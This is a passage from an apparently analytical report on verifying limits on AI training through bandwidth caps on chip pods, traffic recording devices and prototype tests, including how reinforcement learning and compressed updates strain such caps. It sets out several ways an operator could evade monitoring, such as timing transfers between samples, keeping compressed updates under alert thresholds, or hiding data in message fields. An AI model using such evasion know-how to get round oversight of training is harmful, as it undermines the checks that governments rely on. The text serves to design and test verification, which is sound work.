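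An operator may change the network's settings or move a cable after the network drawing is made, so inspectors can compare the building with the drawing at random times and use cameras to cover the periods between visits. Inspectors also need an inventory of each pod's chips, because an operator who adds 64 chips to a pod of 128 can do 50% more training in that pod without sending anything through its capped link.

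The verifier must also confirm that the limiter works as stated. Measuring its average speed during a visit won't reveal short bursts. A 400 Gb/s link moves 50 GB in one second, as much as a 1 Mb/s link carries in 4.6 days. That is enough for four compressed Llama updates like those Covenant-72B's groups exchanged. The limiter therefore needs to keep a tamper-resistant count of all data transferred and should block traffic if it fails.

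Hardware that can't run fast would remove much of this problem. Standard modern Ethernet is too fast, at 1 Gb/s or more, but the old 10 Mb/s version is close to the 11.5 Mb/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate for a busy inference rack. An interface that physically supports only 10 Mb/s would be much harder to alter than a fast one with a software limit, although inspectors would still have to check that nobody had replaced it.

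The limiter's position affects how tight the cap can be. Estimates of inference traffic usually assume two bytes per token. But when a service streams an answer to a customer, it typically wraps every token in text that tells the customer's software how to read it, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate adds about 200 bytes per token. A 72-chip rack that sent out 10,000 tokens per second per chip in this form would need about 145 MB/s, more than twice the 60 MB/s that a Llama pod would upload with Covenant-72B's training settings. To keep the cap tight, the pod has to send bare tokens through the limiter to a server outside, which adds the wrapping.

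Showing that the pod has no undeclared connection is harder. A radio link, an extra cable or a storage device carried between pods could move training data. Scher and Thiergart rely on metal enclosures to block radio signals, and otherwise on the same cameras, random inspections and supply-chain checks. No inspection can prove that a building has no hidden channel, but the operator would need a channel for each participating pod and would have to keep them all working and hidden for months.

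A large secret training run requires tampering with many racks, so inspectors who check a random sample are likely to pick at least one of them. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips in about 1,390 racks, and each rack is a capped pod. By Lucid Computing's figures, a secret run of 10^27 FLOP within a year needs about 110 racks, even if no efficiency is lost. If the operator has tampered with 110 racks, inspectors who examine 36 at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one that was tampered with. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 11 racks, and inspectors would have to examine about 330 for the same chance.

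These numbers hold if inspectors recognise tampering when they see it and the operator can't undo it before they arrive. They show why a cap is easier to check when the prohibited run is very large.

### Network taps and recorded traffic

A network tap copies data without limiting how much is sent. The simplest kind splits the light in an optical fibre, sending part of it to its destination and part to a recording device. The device usually keeps only a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of each message. The operator stores the original data, and if the verifier challenges a message, the operator has to produce data with the same hash.

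Cankaya distinguishes traffic entering or leaving a data centre from traffic inside it. Taps at the outer edge would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, because relatively little data passes there. Optical taps inside would cost roughly 0.2–1.5% of that price, and would probably have to sample the traffic at random because there is too much to capture in full.

Copper cables are harder to tap than fibre because either the tap has to read the electrical signal and resend it, or the switch maker has to change its chips. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year to reach manufacturing. Copper carries most of the traffic inside a rack, while longer links are optical, so taps are easiest to install at the boundary of a rack-sized pod, where a cap would also apply.

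Cankaya and colleagues work out how to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre when neither side trusts the other's electronics. Their device, the Secure Gateway Device, would sit at the entrance to the data centre's internal network, and data would pass through it in several stages:

1. Encrypted traffic from outside arrives at a gateway, which decrypts it.
2. The device replaces technical details that the sender could choose freely, such as certain message numbers, with random values. It also changes the timing of messages. Otherwise the operator could hide information in either.
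3. It hashes the content and sends the hashes to the verifier.
4. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the device is not leaking anything else.

The operator and the verifier must generate the random values in the second stage together, because either side could use values it chose alone to send a secret message. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, then they reveal both numbers and combine them, so neither can control the result.

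When the verifier challenges a message, the operator sends the original data to a separate, protected facility. Computers there repeat the declared work and compare the results, without showing the data to the verifier. This step depends on research outside the Gateway proposal, because AI chips don't always produce exactly the same output when they repeat a computation, and an operator could hide information in the differences.

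Cankaya and colleagues intend recording at the edge to stop the secret export of training results. The operator would have to explain any model that left the building, and any answers that model gave to people outside. Recording would not directly stop secret training, because a company could still join all the pods in a building and train a model without that traffic passing the device.

Joint training between two data centres, however, sends traffic across the edge. A single 100 Gb/s link, a typical size at the edge, could carry the uploads of about 200 Llama pods at Covenant-72B's settings. The device would not slow these uploads, but the operator would later have to account for all of the data.

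| | Cap on each pod | Taps inside the data centre | Recording at the outer edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | Pods can't exchange enough data to train together quickly | The declared work matches the sampled traffic between chips | The declared work accounts for everything that went in and out |
| What it can miss | Training within one pod, and which model a pod runs | Traffic on untapped links and in unsampled periods | Work whose results stay inside the building |
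| What the verifier learns | How the chips are connected and how much data leaves each pod | Fingerprints and times of messages | Fingerprints and times of messages |
| Main costs | New network equipment and less flexible inference | About 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's price | Under 0.01% of the data centre's price |

The percentages cover only the initial cost of the taps. The operator also has to store the original data for as long as the agreement requires. DeepSeek's online service produced 168 billion tokens in one day. At 200 bytes per token, that is about 34 TB, or 12 PB per year at that rate, which a large AI company could easily afford to store. The facility that repeats the work could cost much more, depending on how large a sample it checks.

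Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively little spent on parts. Their design is meant for sites with 100,000 chips or more. A finished system would take longer, because it also requires physical monitoring of the data centre and a working verification facility.

Hidden messages are much less of a problem for a cap than for recording. If an operator disguises training data as answers to users, those bytes still count towards the limit, whereas a recording system has to detect the disguise or remove every place where data could hide. A cap also slows a violation from the start, while recorded evidence may reveal it only after the run has finished.

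Unlike a cap, recording traffic can show which model answered a request, provided the operator can reproduce the answer. It also allows uses that need a lot of bandwidth, such as splitting inference between pods. A sensible combination would put most inference chips in capped pods and record the traffic of the research and training clusters that need fast links, so that the expensive checks cover fewer chips.

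### Limits on outgoing data for model security

AI companies already have some experience using bandwidth limits to protect models from theft. A large model takes up far more space than its answers, so a limit on outgoing data can make the model slow to steal without stopping normal service. Scher and Thiergart compare their cap to a 2024 proposal of this kind by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

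Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary controls on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025, as part of stricter security for Claude Opus 4. The controls limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's parameters, and can block unusual traffic. Anthropic did not publish the limit. The company said it had to learn how data moved out of its systems to develop the controls, and that this also helped it detect attacks.

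Anthropic's limits show that a large AI company can restrict outgoing data while serving customers. They are weaker evidence that a company could cap transfers between pods, because they protect the boundary around Anthropic's models and don't require it to isolate every group of chips inside. Anthropic also wants its own limits to work, whereas an operator bound by an agreement may try to get around them.

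Parameters are also harder to protect because a thief may be able to compress them. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary research suggesting that a stolen model could be compressed to about one bit per parameter, then repaired with further training. At that size, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model takes up 84 GB. The company's whole service sent out about 3.9 MB/s of text, at two bytes per token. If the limit were set at that rate, a thief who could use all of it would have the compressed model in six hours. If the limit also had to allow for 200 bytes of wrapping per token, the theft would take less than four minutes. A security limit therefore depends heavily on detecting and stopping the theft in time.

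Joint training is easier to block because the pods have to send updates repeatedly, and stopping for further training after each one would slow them down.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a stricter approach that combines limited connectivity with fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND thinks such centres can be built with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but says that the restrictions limit their general use. Operators of ordinary AI services, who often change their software and models, would find the restrictions much harder to accept.

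Limits on outgoing data can also protect the operator from the verifier. In the monitoring system that Cankaya outlines, the verifier's equipment would have to work under such limits, so that it could not send the operator's secrets abroad.

### Reversibility

Governments will more readily accept a cap that they can later remove. If researchers learn to train large models safely, or if the agreement ends, operators can reconnect their chips and use them normally. A fixed set would leave operators with permanently restricted hardware. Companies would also resist a factory limit more strongly, because a wrong estimate of future inference traffic could ruin billions of dollars' worth of chips.

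The same property makes a cap easy to abandon. Scher and Thiergart cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which the United States left after a change of government. A state could expel the inspectors, turn every switch to fast mode and start training the same day. Other states would know it had left the agreement, but the equipment would not slow it down.

The warning other governments get then depends on the size and speed of the state's clusters. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 100,000 H100s would need about 290 days for a run of 10^27 FLOP. The same number of chips at the speed Lucid Computing assumes for its newer rack would need only 29 days. They could perform 10^26 FLOP in three days, far too little time for other governments to agree on a response. The warning shrinks as the state adds chips or replaces them with faster ones, even if the cap never changes.

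Governments could get more warning time by removing the fast cables and optical parts and storing them in another country. A cluster of 100,000 chips has at least 100,000 links, so reinstalling these parts would take much longer than turning switches. Operators could no longer use the fast mode to load models and would have to bring new models in on inspected disks. That may be acceptable for pods that run the same few models for months.

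With FlexHEG, the participating governments could adjust the cap together, but no single government could remove it. Each government would then need foreign approval to use its own chips at full speed. It might worry that a rival could refuse during a war, or find a way to disable the chips entirely.

No hardware limit would hold indefinitely against a determined state. Scher and Thiergart note that limits inside the chip would also be hard to maintain over decades, because a state could build its own unregulated chips. For an agreement meant to last a few years, a reversible cap in the network equipment looks like the best starting point, because it works with existing chips and the parties can correct mistakes. To protect against a sudden withdrawal, governments also need to limit how many chips each country can reconnect, or keep some of the hardware out of its reach.

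## What tests on real hardware have shown

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured how much traffic passes between servers during training and inference in the prototype that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team published on 30 July 2026. They also drafted a procedure for a prover (the operator who claims to follow the cap) to report its traffic to a verifier.

### The prototype

The test cluster had two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. A 100 Gb/s Ethernet link joined the servers, so at most 12.5 GB/s could pass in each direction. The chips inside a server exchanged data at about 32 GB/s, roughly a twentieth of the speed inside a normal training server.

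They ran these workloads:

- ordinary training of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, for 400 steps
- ordinary training of a 3.7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model
- text inference with Llama 2 70B, which ran entirely on one server
- image generation with Stable Diffusion XL, at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels
- video generation with Wan2.2, in clips of about five seconds
- DiLoCo training of Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 steps between exchanges.

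A small monitoring program on each server read the network card's counters and sent the totals to a database every 15 seconds. The graphs mostly show five-minute averages. There were two alerts, one for traffic above 1 MB/s and one for more than 2 GB in an hour.

The reporting procedure has three steps. First, the two parties agree on a limit. The prover then installs the verifier's monitoring program and vouches that it covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered the figures. Finally, the verifier checks a live dashboard or regular reports. To vouch for these claims, the prover can simply give its word or use a security chip that cryptographically confirms which software is running. The chip helps show that the figures are unaltered, but it can't rule out an undeclared cable, so confirming that every link is covered still requires an inspection.

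### The measurements

The last column of the table is calculated from the measurements and the sizes of the models.

| Workload | Traffic between servers | Alert at 1 MB/s | Expected effect of a hard limit at 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s on average | Triggered | At least 2,000 times slower if run unchanged |
| DiLoCo | Bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB/s | Triggered | 4.4 hours per exchange |
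| Text inference | About 10 KB/s | Not triggered | None |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 KB/s | Not triggered | Short delays |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps | Not triggered | Short delays |
| Loading Llama 2 70B | Above 1 MB/s | Triggered unless exempt | 39 hours |

Ordinary training used over 200,000 times as much bandwidth as text inference. Part of that difference comes from the training method. Sarbakysh and Moskvin spread one copy of the model over all four chips, so at every step each server had to fetch its missing parameters twice and then exchange gradients. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is at least 24 GB each way per step. Each server had enough memory for a full copy of the model, and with plain data parallelism the servers would have exchanged only 16 GB. A developer trying to save bandwidth would choose plain data parallelism, but it would still need far more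 than 1 MB/s.

DiLoCo reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Only about two to six exchanges fit within 100 GB, depending on numerical precision and whether the total counts traffic in both directions. The two researchers say that training still progressed, but so few exchanges provide little evidence of how the method affects the finished model's quality.

### Alerts and hard limits

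An alert notifies the verifier when traffic crosses a threshold but lets it through, while a hard limit makes the excess traffic wait. The prototype's results support the alert. Sarbakysh and Moskvin infer from the same measurements that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would stop prohibited runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but they don't describe a run with that limit switched on.

For ordinary training, the inference is safe because moving 10 TB at 1 MB/s would take 116 days, or 58 days if the 10 TB counts traffic in both directions, compared with about an hour at the measured speeds.

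A 1 MB/s limit has a much weaker effect on DiLoCo. The net change to an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB at two bytes per entry, so sending it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At four bytes per entry, it takes nearly nine hours. If each training step lasts five seconds, the 500 steps between exchanges take 42 minutes. The servers would spend most of their time waiting, and the run would be about seven times slower even at two bytes per entry.

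One server working alone could do the same training as two in about twice the time, so a developer with two servers wouldn't accept a greater slowdown than that. A two-server test therefore can't demonstrate the 100-fold slowdown that the cap's designers want, however tight the cap is.

Compression changes the result, because with Covenant-72B's settings an update for this model shrinks from 16 GB to about 220 MB. It would pass through a 1 MB/s limit in under four minutes, while the servers continued training. A transfer kept slightly below 1 MB/s would trigger neither alert, since two such updates every 42 minutes add up to well under 2 GB per hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that their mechanism withstands DiLoCo, but they tested only a version that sent uncompressed updates in bursts as fast as it could, which they call a naive bypass attempt.

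The monitor can also miss transfers made between its 15-second samples. The two researchers warn that an operator could time its transfers to avoid the 1 MB/s alert, and only the hourly total would then reveal them. At the link's full speed, 2 GB takes less than a fifth of a second. A hard limit doesn't have this weakness because it acts on all traffic, sampled or not.

An alert disrupts legitimate transfers less than a hard limit does. An operator that triggers an alert by loading a new model has to explain the transfer, whereas a hard limit would delay the model by more than a day. Verifiers could therefore set alerts lower than hard limits and use them to find unusual traffic. The prototype's hourly alert is already stricter than 1 MB/s, since 2 GB per hour averages 0.56 MB/s. Image generation at a steady 700 KB/s would trigger it after 48 minutes.

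An alert alone is a poor safeguard against a government that has decided to break an agreement. It would give other governments useful warning, but training could continue while they discussed what to do.

### From four chips to a production cluster

The prototype shows that simple monitoring can distinguish ordinary training from light inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could deploy simple software monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, and they have published their code. But their 1 MB/s threshold doesn't transfer directly to a production cluster.

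The text test used only 10 KB/s mainly because its request rate was low. It sent one request every two seconds and received answers of about 500 words, or roughly 330 tokens per second. The researchers estimate that a busy rack of 72 newer chips handles 720,000 tokens per second. If traffic grew in proportion, 10 KB/s would become more than 20 MB/s, or 20 times the proposed hard limit. The real figure is probably lower, because the 10 KB/s also includes prompts and perhaps background traffic that would not grow with the number of answers.

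In the AI-produced analysis behind its own proposed cap, Lucid Computing estimates that a 72-chip rack would receive up to 1.8 MB/s of text, or 5–6 MB/s with encryption, message formatting and repeated transmissions. Requests with many images could bring in 30–60 MB/s. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but they suggest that a busy rack would often exceed 1 MB/s in legitimate use.

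The image test transferred 700 KB/s at one image every two seconds, or about 1.4 MB per image, so a hard limit of 1 MB/s would allow only about 0.7 such images per second.

For training, the 1 MB/s limit is too loose on a small cluster. It gives each chip in a two-chip server 500 KB/s, but each chip in a 72-chip rack only 14 KB/s. At the lower rate, the uncompressed DiLoCo exchange would take almost a week instead of 4.4 hours. A test with fewer chips therefore needs a proportionally lower limit, or it will make joint training look easier than it would be in a real pod.

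The boundary would also sit in a different place in production. In the text test, the whole model sat on one server, so the link between servers carried none of the model's internal traffic. Production services often spread a large model over dozens of chips in many servers, and alerts on every server would then go off constantly during normal service. The alerts belong at the edge of the whole pod, but the prototype had no pod of several servers to test this on.

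The training tests were similarly small. Both ordinary runs were fine-tuning rather than pretraining, but this makes little difference to traffic because the gradient is the same size in both. A bigger limitation is that the test had only two groups, while a very large prohibited run might need a hundred or more.

The measurements rely on an honest operator and are also incomplete. The monitor covers only the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each server, so it would miss traffic through a second card or a management network. This was enough for the experiment because the two researchers who ran it had no reason to cheat. They present the software as a possible confidence-building measure within one country and say it is not ready for production.

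### Limiting traffic with a network card

In 2026, Amodo Design built a limiter that runs on programmable network cards (data processing units) and restricts the traffic of a single tray, one of the slide-in units that make up a rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the work a success and say it supports the case for caps. However, they don't give the speed limit or say whether anyone tried to get around it, so their account is evidence that the device can be built, but we can't judge from it whether the device is secure.

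A tray is much smaller than the pods in most proposals. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, each of the 18 trays holds four chips, and separate copper links carry the fast traffic between trays. A card on the tray's outside port would not affect those links, so the rack could still work as one pod. Limiting the whole rack to 1.44 MB/s would mean limiting each of the 18 cards to 80 KB/s. The trays' other outside ports would need limiters too.

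Amodo Design has also tested how fast equipment can hash network traffic, which takes much more processing than limiting it. The company used a 400 Gb/s link and Nvidia's BlueField-3, a data processing unit made for that speed. The card's built-in encryption hardware reached only about 162 Gb/s because it had to read every message from memory and write it back. A 32-core server kept up with the full link when messages were 4,096 bytes or longer, but not when they were very small.

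Amodo Design concludes that using one server per link is unlikely to be acceptable when a verifier has to record more than 10,000 links, and that some plans will probably need custom chips. A cap would make recording much easier, because a link limited to 1 MB/s carries 1/50,000 as much data as a 400 Gb/s link. Even the slower card could record it using very little of its capacity. A verifier that caps each pod could therefore keep fingerprints of everything that crosses the pod's boundary at little extra cost.

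### Which experiment to run next

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list repeating their tests on newer hardware as their first piece of future work, followed by trying to defeat the mechanism. Repeating the tests would be easy, but they expect similar results, so it would add little. A more informative test would switch on a hard limit and let a skilled team try to train a model under it by any method.

The test could use 16 servers with eight H100s each and an 8-billion-parameter model, which fits easily on one server. At 20 KB/s per chip, about what a busy inference rack needs, each server would have 160 KB/s of bandwidth in each direction. Sending one update with Covenant-72B's compression would take about 23 minutes. In that time, a server could complete around 230 training steps if it processed as many tokens per step as Covenant-72B's groups did.

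The test would show whether such strong compression still works at intervals far longer than Covenant-72B's 30 steps. Downloads would be harder still, because one exchange would take nearly six hours, or about 3,500 steps, if each server had to fetch the updates of all 15 others separately. The team would therefore need a way to merge and recompress the updates.

The result has to be compared with one server training alone for the same length of time and with all 16 training together without a cap. In two weeks, the 16 servers could process more than a trillion tokens. At the $2–4 per chip-hour that Lucid Computing assumes in its cost estimates, the three runs would cost about $180,000 to $350,000, not counting staff or failed attempts.

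The same limit should also be tested on a server that answers recorded customer requests, including images and long documents, at full load. If the server can't keep up, 20 KB/s per chip is too low for normal service, and the training test has to be repeated with a higher limit.

Lucid Computing's design needs a different experiment, because it also relies on its random router to hinder joint training. Testers should first try to exploit a weakness that the company identified in its own analysis. An operator who controls which pods sit behind each router could give all the pods in one group the same part of a model. It would then not matter which of them received the data, and the claimed slowdown of at least 350-fold could fall to about 25-fold.

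Lucid Computing suggests that auditors regularly reassign pods to routers at random. A cheating operator would then have to move 14 to 30 TB into each pod through the capped link, which would take 30 to 70 hours after each reassignment. The company's analysis assumes at least 100 pods per group, but testers could start with 100 single chips in place of pods if they reduced the bandwidth and model size to match.

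If the 16 capped servers produce a model no better than one server does alone, the cap will have prevented useful joint training, at least at that scale and with the best methods the team could find. If they produce a model nearly as good as the one trained without a cap, then a cap loose enough for normal inference won't stop joint training of models that fit in a single pod.

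## Reinforcement learning and other training that communicates little

Developers continue to improve their models after pretraining, and some of the methods they use consist mostly of inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this as a drawback of their mechanism, because a cap relies on a large difference in traffic, which holds mainly for pretraining that updates all of a model's parameters. A cap may not work against reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small part of the model, and they leave both questions for future work.

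The objection becomes stronger as models gain more of their capability outside pretraining. There is no reliable public figure for how much of the leading developers' training compute goes to reinforcement learning, but Kryś and colleagues report that developers use it to train most reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

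Pretraining uses existing text, but in reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a run in which the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with the help of volunteers' chips around the world. Each round had four steps:

1. Inference workers took 256 maths and coding problems and wrote 16 attempts at each, or 4,096 in total.
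2. A program gave each attempt a score of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, with an adjustment for length. It compared maths answers with the known solution and ran code against a set of tests.
3. A central training cluster used the scored attempts to update the model, in eight optimiser steps of 512 attempts each.
4. The cluster sent the new parameters to the workers, which used them for later attempts.

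The update depends on how each attempt's score compares with the others at the same problem. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. INTELLECT-2's workers therefore kept generating attempts until they had a full batch with nonzero values.

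The first step is ordinary inference, and the second requires little computation on AI chips. Only the third resembles pretraining, and it can happen in one place. The workers don't exchange gradients or any other data with one another. They send text to the trainer, which sends back parameters.

Kryś and colleagues write that a model can easily make 1,000 forward passes in reinforcement learning for every backward pass, compared with one for one in pretraining. This ratio overstates the difference in computation, because the model needs a forward pass for each token it writes but can learn from a whole attempt in a single backward pass. In INTELLECT-2, inference took about 4.5 times as much computation as training. Jaghouar and colleagues expect inference's share to rise, because a model needs more attempts for each success on harder problems.

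### What INTELLECT-2 had to send

The text needs very little bandwidth. If attempts average 10,000 tokens, the longest target length in the main run, 4,096 of them total 82 MB at two bytes per token. A round lasted about 22 minutes, so all the workers together would have sent about 62 KB/s. Discarded attempts add to this, but even ten times as much text would fit within the 2.1 MB/s cap considered earlier for a single pod's link.

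The parameters are much larger. Each worker had to receive 62 GB per round, which took 14 minutes on average at about 590 Mb/s. Spread over the whole round, that is 47 MB/s, or 22 times the cap.

During these deliveries, the workers kept working with older parameters, so the trainer learned from attempts by a version of the model that was two rounds out of date. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four rounds did not slow learning. But tolerating delay doesn't make up for a lack of bandwidth. At 2.1 MB/s, each delivery would take over eight hours, while the trainer would produce a new version every 22 minutes.

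INTELLECT-2 is better evidence of how much data decentralised reinforcement learning transfers than of how much it can improve a model. It scored 78.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 76.6% for QwQ-32B, the model it started from. It improved by less than two points on a coding test and got slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the large amount of reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already undergone. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they can't tell whether decentralised training was the cause.

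### Why the updates have become so small

A trainer does not have to send every parameter after every round. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the values that inference workers use stay exactly the same from one optimiser step to the next.

The reason is rounding. The trainer keeps each parameter as a precise 32-bit number, but the workers use a 16-bit version with far fewer digits. The 16-bit version usually changes only when the precise one has moved by about 1/256 of its size. For a parameter of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. Reinforcement learning takes small steps, typically around 0.000003 per parameter, so it would take about 13 steps in the same direction to change the 16-bit value. Larger steps would change more values, but they made training unstable in these experiments.

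The trainer can therefore send only the changed values and their positions, and the workers can reconstruct the new model exactly. Miahi and Belilovsky used this method over the public internet to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one for maths and one for code. This cut the average update from 14 GB to 108 MB, a factor of about 130, and both models kept improving.

The method also works on larger models. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that at least 98% of values were unchanged in each of four models of up to 671 billion parameters. For the largest, they estimated that a full update would be 1,342 GB and the changes alone about 31 GB. Further lossless compression should reduce each changed value from 6 bytes to about 3.2, for a total of 16.5 GB. In a 500-step comparison on a 30-billion-parameter model, full and partial updates led to almost identical rewards.

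The next table shows how long one delivery would take under two caps. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it assumes 65-fold compression instead of 130-fold, because INTELLECT-2 made eight optimiser steps between deliveries, and roughly twice as many values change over eight steps as over one.

| Update | Size | Delivery at 2.1 MB/s | Delivery at 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, all values | 62 GB | 8.2 hours | 5.7 days |
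| 32 billion parameters, changes only | about 1 GB | 8 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 671 billion parameters, all values | 1,342 GB | 7.4 days | 124 days |
| 671 billion parameters, changes only | 16.5 GB | 2.2 hours | 37 hours |

With INTELLECT-2's 22-minute rounds, the looser cap would not slow deliveries for the smaller model. For the larger one, a delivery would take as long as six rounds. The trainer could wait, which would make the run about six times slower. Alternatively, the workers could use parameters more than six rounds old, a longer delay than Jaghouar and colleagues tested. The tighter cap of 1 Mb/s would still be a serious obstacle for both models, but it is too low for a busy inference rack.

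Lower-precision inference will probably shrink the updates further. Hu and colleagues found that 0.07% of values changed in an 8-bit version of the 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.61% in the 16-bit version. If the 671-billion-parameter model behaved the same way, its update would pass through the looser cap in under 15 minutes.

Companies already train models this way. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-software company Cursor, describes a run with inference clusters in the United States and Europe. After every training step, the trainer uploaded compressed model updates to ordinary cloud storage, and each cluster downloaded them without connecting directly to the trainer. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) covers compressed, bit-exact updates for models with around a trillion parameters. Developers have commercial reasons to keep improving these methods, as they do with low-communication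 pretraining.

### How large a run one training pod can support

Even when updates fit easily within the cap, a single pod that does all the training (the third step of each round) can use only a limited number of attempts from other pods.

Suppose a run needs r times as much computation for inference as for training. One training pod can then keep r inference pods busy, assuming that all pods are equally fast at their tasks. With P pods and no cap, the developer could divide both kinds of work among all of them. If the cap leaves one pod to do the training, the slowdown is

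max(1, P / (1 + r)).

With 128 pods and INTELLECT-2's ratio of 4.5, the run would be 23 times slower, close to the 28-fold slowdown that the 2.1 MB/s cap causes for pretraining Llama with Covenant-72B's methods. At a ratio of 30, the run would be four times slower, and at 127 there would be no slowdown.

The ratio also determines how much computation a capped run can use. At the speed Lucid Computing assumes, a 72-chip rack performs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. Adding 4.5 racks to generate attempts brings the total to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and adding 100 brings it to about 9 × 10^26. If Jaghouar and colleagues are right that inference will take a growing share, caps will restrict reinforcement learning less each year.

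A developer could also divide the training step between pods, but the pods would then have to exchange much more data. Miahi and Belilovsky combined DiLoCo with their method of sending only changes, using four trainers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, each trainer sent 1.77 GB per exchange, compared with 30.5 GB in ordinary DiLoCo. The models learned about as well with either method.

At 2.1 MB/s, sending 1.77 GB takes 14 minutes. Miahi and Belilovsky assume 50 seconds of computing between exchanges, so four trainers would be slower than one. With a 32-billion-parameter model and 22-minute rounds, four trainers would gain little or nothing over one. Each upload would take nearly an hour, and downloads would take longer because each trainer also needs the changes that the others selected.

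Longer intervals between exchanges are also harder to use in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. As each trainer moves away from the shared model, the workers' attempts match the model it is updating less well. Miahi and Belilovsky found that the longest stable interval was eight steps, and only four for one model, compared with the 500 used in the first DiLoCo experiments. The cap therefore still restricts the training part of reinforcement learning, at least with the methods tested so far. Those reinforcement learning tests used models of at most 7 billion parameters and covered only maths problems.

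### Synthetic data

Developers can also have a finished model generate text and use that text to train another model. Scher and Thiergart concede that a cap would not prevent the inference that generates this text. They say interconnect limits might not slow development substantially if generating the data came to account for most of the cost of training.

Synthetic data is harder to restrict than reinforcement learning because the pods that generate it don't need updates and can run one unchanged model for months. The text leaves the pods the same way answers to customers do, so a cap that permits normal service doesn't slow it.

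A 2.1 MB/s link also delivers the text to the trainer about 50 times faster than a Llama pod can train on it.

A cap still limits training on the new text, and the formula for reinforcement learning shows by how much. Writing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it. If the two models are the same size and the developer uses every token once, r is one third, and a run on 128 pods with a single training pod is 96 times slower. If the developer keeps only the best 1% of the text, r rises to 33 and the slowdown falls to less than four. Caps are therefore weakest when developers use a lot of computation to produce a small amount of very good data.

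### Training only a few parameters

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way of fine-tuning a model without changing its original parameters. A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

new matrix = W + B × A.

If W has 16,384 rows and columns, it contains 268 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain about 524,000 numbers, or 1/512 as many. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the trainable part would be about 1.6 GB instead of 810 GB.

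This reduction alone is not enough to get around a cap. Pods that exchanged 1.6 GB in every 6.2-second step would each need about 255 MB/s, which is 120 times the 2.1 MB/s cap. If Covenant-72B's methods cut LoRA's traffic by the same factor as in Covenant-72B's own training, the requirement would fall to about 0.12 MB/s, and even the 1 Mb/s cap would not slow training. This needs testing, because LoRA has already removed much of the redundancy that compression relies on, so the savings may not multiply.

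LoRA trains few parameters and is a method for adapting an existing model. Most fine-tuning needs little computation compared with pretraining, so one pod can often do it alone, in which case the cap has no effect. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call for research into whether LoRA could also work for pretraining. If it could, the traffic estimates behind current proposals would be far too high.

LoRA can also make deliveries smaller in reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues' system sends the added matrices whole, because they are small and nearly all their values change. For a model as large as Llama, sending 1.6 GB every 22 minutes takes 1.2 MB/s, which is under the looser cap.

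### Models made of separately trained parts

Several pods could each train a model on a different subject and combine the results only at the end. The simplest way to combine them is to average their parameters, which requires each pod to send its whole model once. At 2.1 MB/s, sending a model of Llama's size would add about 5% to the length of a three-month run. If the developer instead keeps the models separate and sends each question to the most suitable one, the pods don't need to exchange parameters at all.

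A cap therefore does little to slow this kind of development. Any protection comes from the weakness of the method itself, since each part gets only as much training as one pod can provide. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest merging models trained on different kinds of reasoning, which they think could let decentralised reinforcement learning use about ten times as much computation. They did not test this, and they say it is an open question whether merging works for reasoning tasks. Toth and Oprisa's BlockTrain, which trains blocks of layers separately, has been tried only on a very small model.

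A hundred separately trained specialist models could each stay below a limit on training compute but together use nearly a hundred times that limit. An agreement therefore has to define whether they count as one model, which can't be determined by counting the bytes sent between clusters.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of caps can point out that reinforcement learning still has to deliver new parameters. This argument is good if the operator loads models through a separate fast link, because the server that checks each transfer would detect a new version every 22 minutes, or about 65 per day, far more than a normal customer service needs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's point that loading a model is a one-way transfer, unlike training, is less helpful here, because in reinforcement learning, too, nearly all the data sent to an inference pod is parameters and only text comes back.

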